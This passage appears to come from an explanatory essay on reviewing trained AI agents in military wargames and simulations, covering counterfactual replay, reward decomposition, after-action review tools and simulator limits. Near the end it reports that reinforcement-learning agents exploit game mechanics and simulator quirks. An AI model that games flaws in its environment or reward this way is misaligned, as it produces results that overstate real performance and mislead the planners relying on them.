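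Chance and colleagues used heatmaps of the units' positions and played back individual campaigns to explain Red's tactics. Red's fighters gathered in the southwest, where they destroyed Blue aircraft on their way to attack a satellite ground station. Chance and colleagues concluded that Red had learned to protect the station because satellite observations helped it win. A heatmap alone can't establish this, but the planners could test it by switching off the satellite, retraining Red and checking whether the fighters still went there.

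An older approach uses a scripted opponent. In *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021), an agent learned to command forces in a version of StarCraft II. In one setting, the game's built-in bot played Red and launched an all-out attack. A plan that beats this bot might fail against an enemy who waits. For comparison, a person also played 10 battles against the bot, so the standard error of that person's success rate could be up to 16 percentage points.

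### Comparing averages and predictions

*Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (2025) compares the actions that a trained pilot agent chose with alternatives that the paper calls counterfactual, using the average reward over 1,000 evaluation episodes. Because the study doesn't infer the random factors in any one fight, the comparison can show that a manoeuvre is usually better, but not that it would have saved a particular aircraft. The simulation has one learning agent and one enemy, so the study doesn't have to consider how teammates would have responded.

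In *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics*, Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues (2025) review methods for explaining multi-agent reinforcement learning and adapt several of them to teams in simulated air combat. They aim to understand how the trained models behave and to connect the tactics with reasoning that people can follow, for use in planning and in training military personnel, neither of which requires the random noise from a recorded fight.

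Another approach, reward decomposition, needs no new simulation. *Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat* (Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues, 2024) uses it to explain an air-combat agent. The method splits an action's expected reward into parts. Suppose the expected reward is 8 for turning (5 for position and 3 for safety) and 6 for climbing (2 for position and 4 for safety). The agent turns because the expected gain in position is larger than the expected loss in safety. If the agent picks the action with the highest expected reward, this explains its choice even when the expected rewards are wrong, so the explanation can't show that turning was the better choice.

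In *Risk Management*, Amos-Binks and Weber use statistical methods for estimating causal effects to study how a situation affects the behaviour of StarCraft agents. They find that nearly all the agents respond to a risk once they have observed it, and that many also prepare for it beforehand. These findings describe general tendencies, so they don't establish whether an agent would have built a defence in one particular game if it had never seen the enemy's scouts.

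### Tools for after-action review

The software company Kitware developed *MIXTAPE*, an open-source toolkit, with Penn State University under a US Army programme. The toolkit plays back recorded episodes, shows two of them side by side and charts the parts of the reward over time. It can also represent a policy as a state machine, a diagram of decision points and the transitions between them. To detect when teammates coordinate, it compares activity inside the agents' networks.

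Kitware presents these as tools for understanding why agents make specific choices. Its account describes no function that infers the noise of an episode and reruns the episode with one action changed. "Replay" here means playing back the recorded episode. The side-by-side view compares two episodes with different random events, so a difference in the results may be due to luck. The account also gives no results from user studies, although such studies are part of the company's approach.

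Khanna and colleagues adapted the Army's method into a seven-step review procedure and tested it on people. A facilitator first explains the setting and the agent's objective. Then, for each decision, the facilitator goes over what was supposed to happen, and an assessor identifies what happened, describes why, and writes down what they learned. At the end, the assessor draws lessons from all the decisions together.

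The participants looked for faults in the reasoning of an agent that played a StarCraft II game with up to 40 decision points. Everyone could watch the game and see a full explanation of the agent's reasoning, but only some followed the procedure. On average, those who did were almost six times as likely to find any given fault, and they also located the faults more precisely. Since everyone had the same explanations, the advantage came from having an orderly way to use them.

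The procedure relies on the assessors' judgement and the agent's own predictions instead of a counterfactual calculation. In an earlier study by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, participants showed that some of the agent's predictions were false. People can check a prediction about the action the agent took against what happened next in the game, but to check one about a rejected action, they have to run the game again.

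### Which decisions mattered in Global 21?

A large wargame with human players is harder to review. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk describe Global 21, a game at the US Naval War College with over 700 participants and nine 20-hour days of play. Analysts uploaded data from the game to MAGE, a multi-agent AI system developed by the Air Force Wargaming Institute, and compared its findings with their own. They also tried several language models.

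According to their 2026 account, such tools can struggle to identify which individual player decisions mattered operationally and to separate important developments from the background noise of combat. The account is based on one game and the tools available on a secure network, and better models may do better. But whether a decision mattered is also a counterfactual question, which data from a single game can't answer alone. A language model that summarises the data may pick out the decisions people discussed most, which need not be the ones that changed the result.

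The analysts also had to work out who had made each decision. Commanders and their staffs planned and wrote orders, but the simulation needed exact courses, speeds and timings, which a small group of players called the Battle Watch supplied while it ran. Suppose a commander orders a ship north, the Battle Watch chooses a high speed, and the enemy detects the ship. To review the order, the analysts need to know whether the Battle Watch would have chosen the same speed on another course. With trained agents, they could run the policy to find out. They can't do this with people, and asking the players afterwards is a poor substitute because the players know how the game ended.

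Rerunning the simulation would cover only part of the game, because the simulation helped determine whether forces could find and track some of the ships, while human adjudicators reacted to events and judged other results.

### What a sound review has to state

Red Force Response, the fighter-jet study and MIXTAPE all leave out abduction, yet a reader could easily take their results for statements about what would have happened in a particular episode. To prevent this, reviewers should state six choices. For the late ambulance, they would be:

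- Episode: the trip on which the ambulance was late, from the moment the dispatcher chose the route. If the replay started an hour earlier with new random events, the crash might not happen.
- Alternative: the town road, with the same ambulance and departure time. "A faster response" would be too vague to simulate.
- Responses of others: drivers divert as they usually do after a crash, instead of repeating their recorded routes or making way because they know the ambulance is coming. In a wargame, the reviewers have to make the same choice for the opponent.
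- Noise: the crash would have happened whichever route the ambulance took. The reviewers average over the traffic lights on the town road, because the record contains no information about them.
- Outcome: arrival in time. If the reviewers measured the patient's survival instead, the difference between the routes might be smaller.
- Uncertainty: with 100 replays, the 30 percent has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The reviewers should also report the range of answers under other noise assumptions. If nobody had recorded the crash, the overall arrival rates would allow any answer from 0 to 100 percent.

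The choice of outcome affects which course of action looks best. In the bridge scenario, Red's units earned rewards for destroying Blue's forces. They received no direct penalty for losing an aircraft, although only surviving units shared in the final reward for victory. A stronger penalty for losses might have led to more cautious tactics and fewer wins, so a planner who reads about the 91 percent also needs to know what the units were rewarded for.

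### From the simulator to the world

A simulator can't show the effect of anything it leaves out. The one in the bridge scenario has no fuel, fatigue or morale, so a plan that exhausts its crews does no worse for it. Chance and colleagues therefore intend it for use alongside a more detailed simulator. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers only close-range fights and keeps the aircraft's low-level controllers fixed. Pierron and Lahire explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (2026) that close-range fighting was typical of early air combat, which has since changed several times.

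Practical limits can also shape the exercise. Compton and colleagues warn that if a model takes an hour to run, designers may be tempted to arrange the turns around it. Designers may also have to translate players' decisions into a format the model accepts. Any part of a decision lost in this translation is missing from the review.

Trained agents may also find tactics that work only because of a quirk in the simulator. In *AVA* (2025), seven people with different levels of StarCraft II experience rated agents without knowing how each had been built. The experts criticised the agents trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning for often exploiting the game's mechanics, with average ratings between 1.3 and 2.0 out of 5. The group was small, and the comparison favoured the paper's own system. Still, the problem is serious when searching for the best alternative, because the search will tend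 to select plans whose success the simulator overestimates.

Checking a simulator against overall success rates isn't enough either, as with the two hospital ward simulators. A second ambulance simulator might match the overall rates but give the town road a 70 percent chance of success after a motorway crash, instead of 30.

The service can check which answer is right using its records of trips by the town road. Out of 100 such trips, about 20 would have coincided with a crash on the motorway. An arrival rate of 30 percent on those 20 trips would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish it from 70 percent. A military staff reviewing an unusual operation may have no comparable cases, in which case it would have to report both answers.
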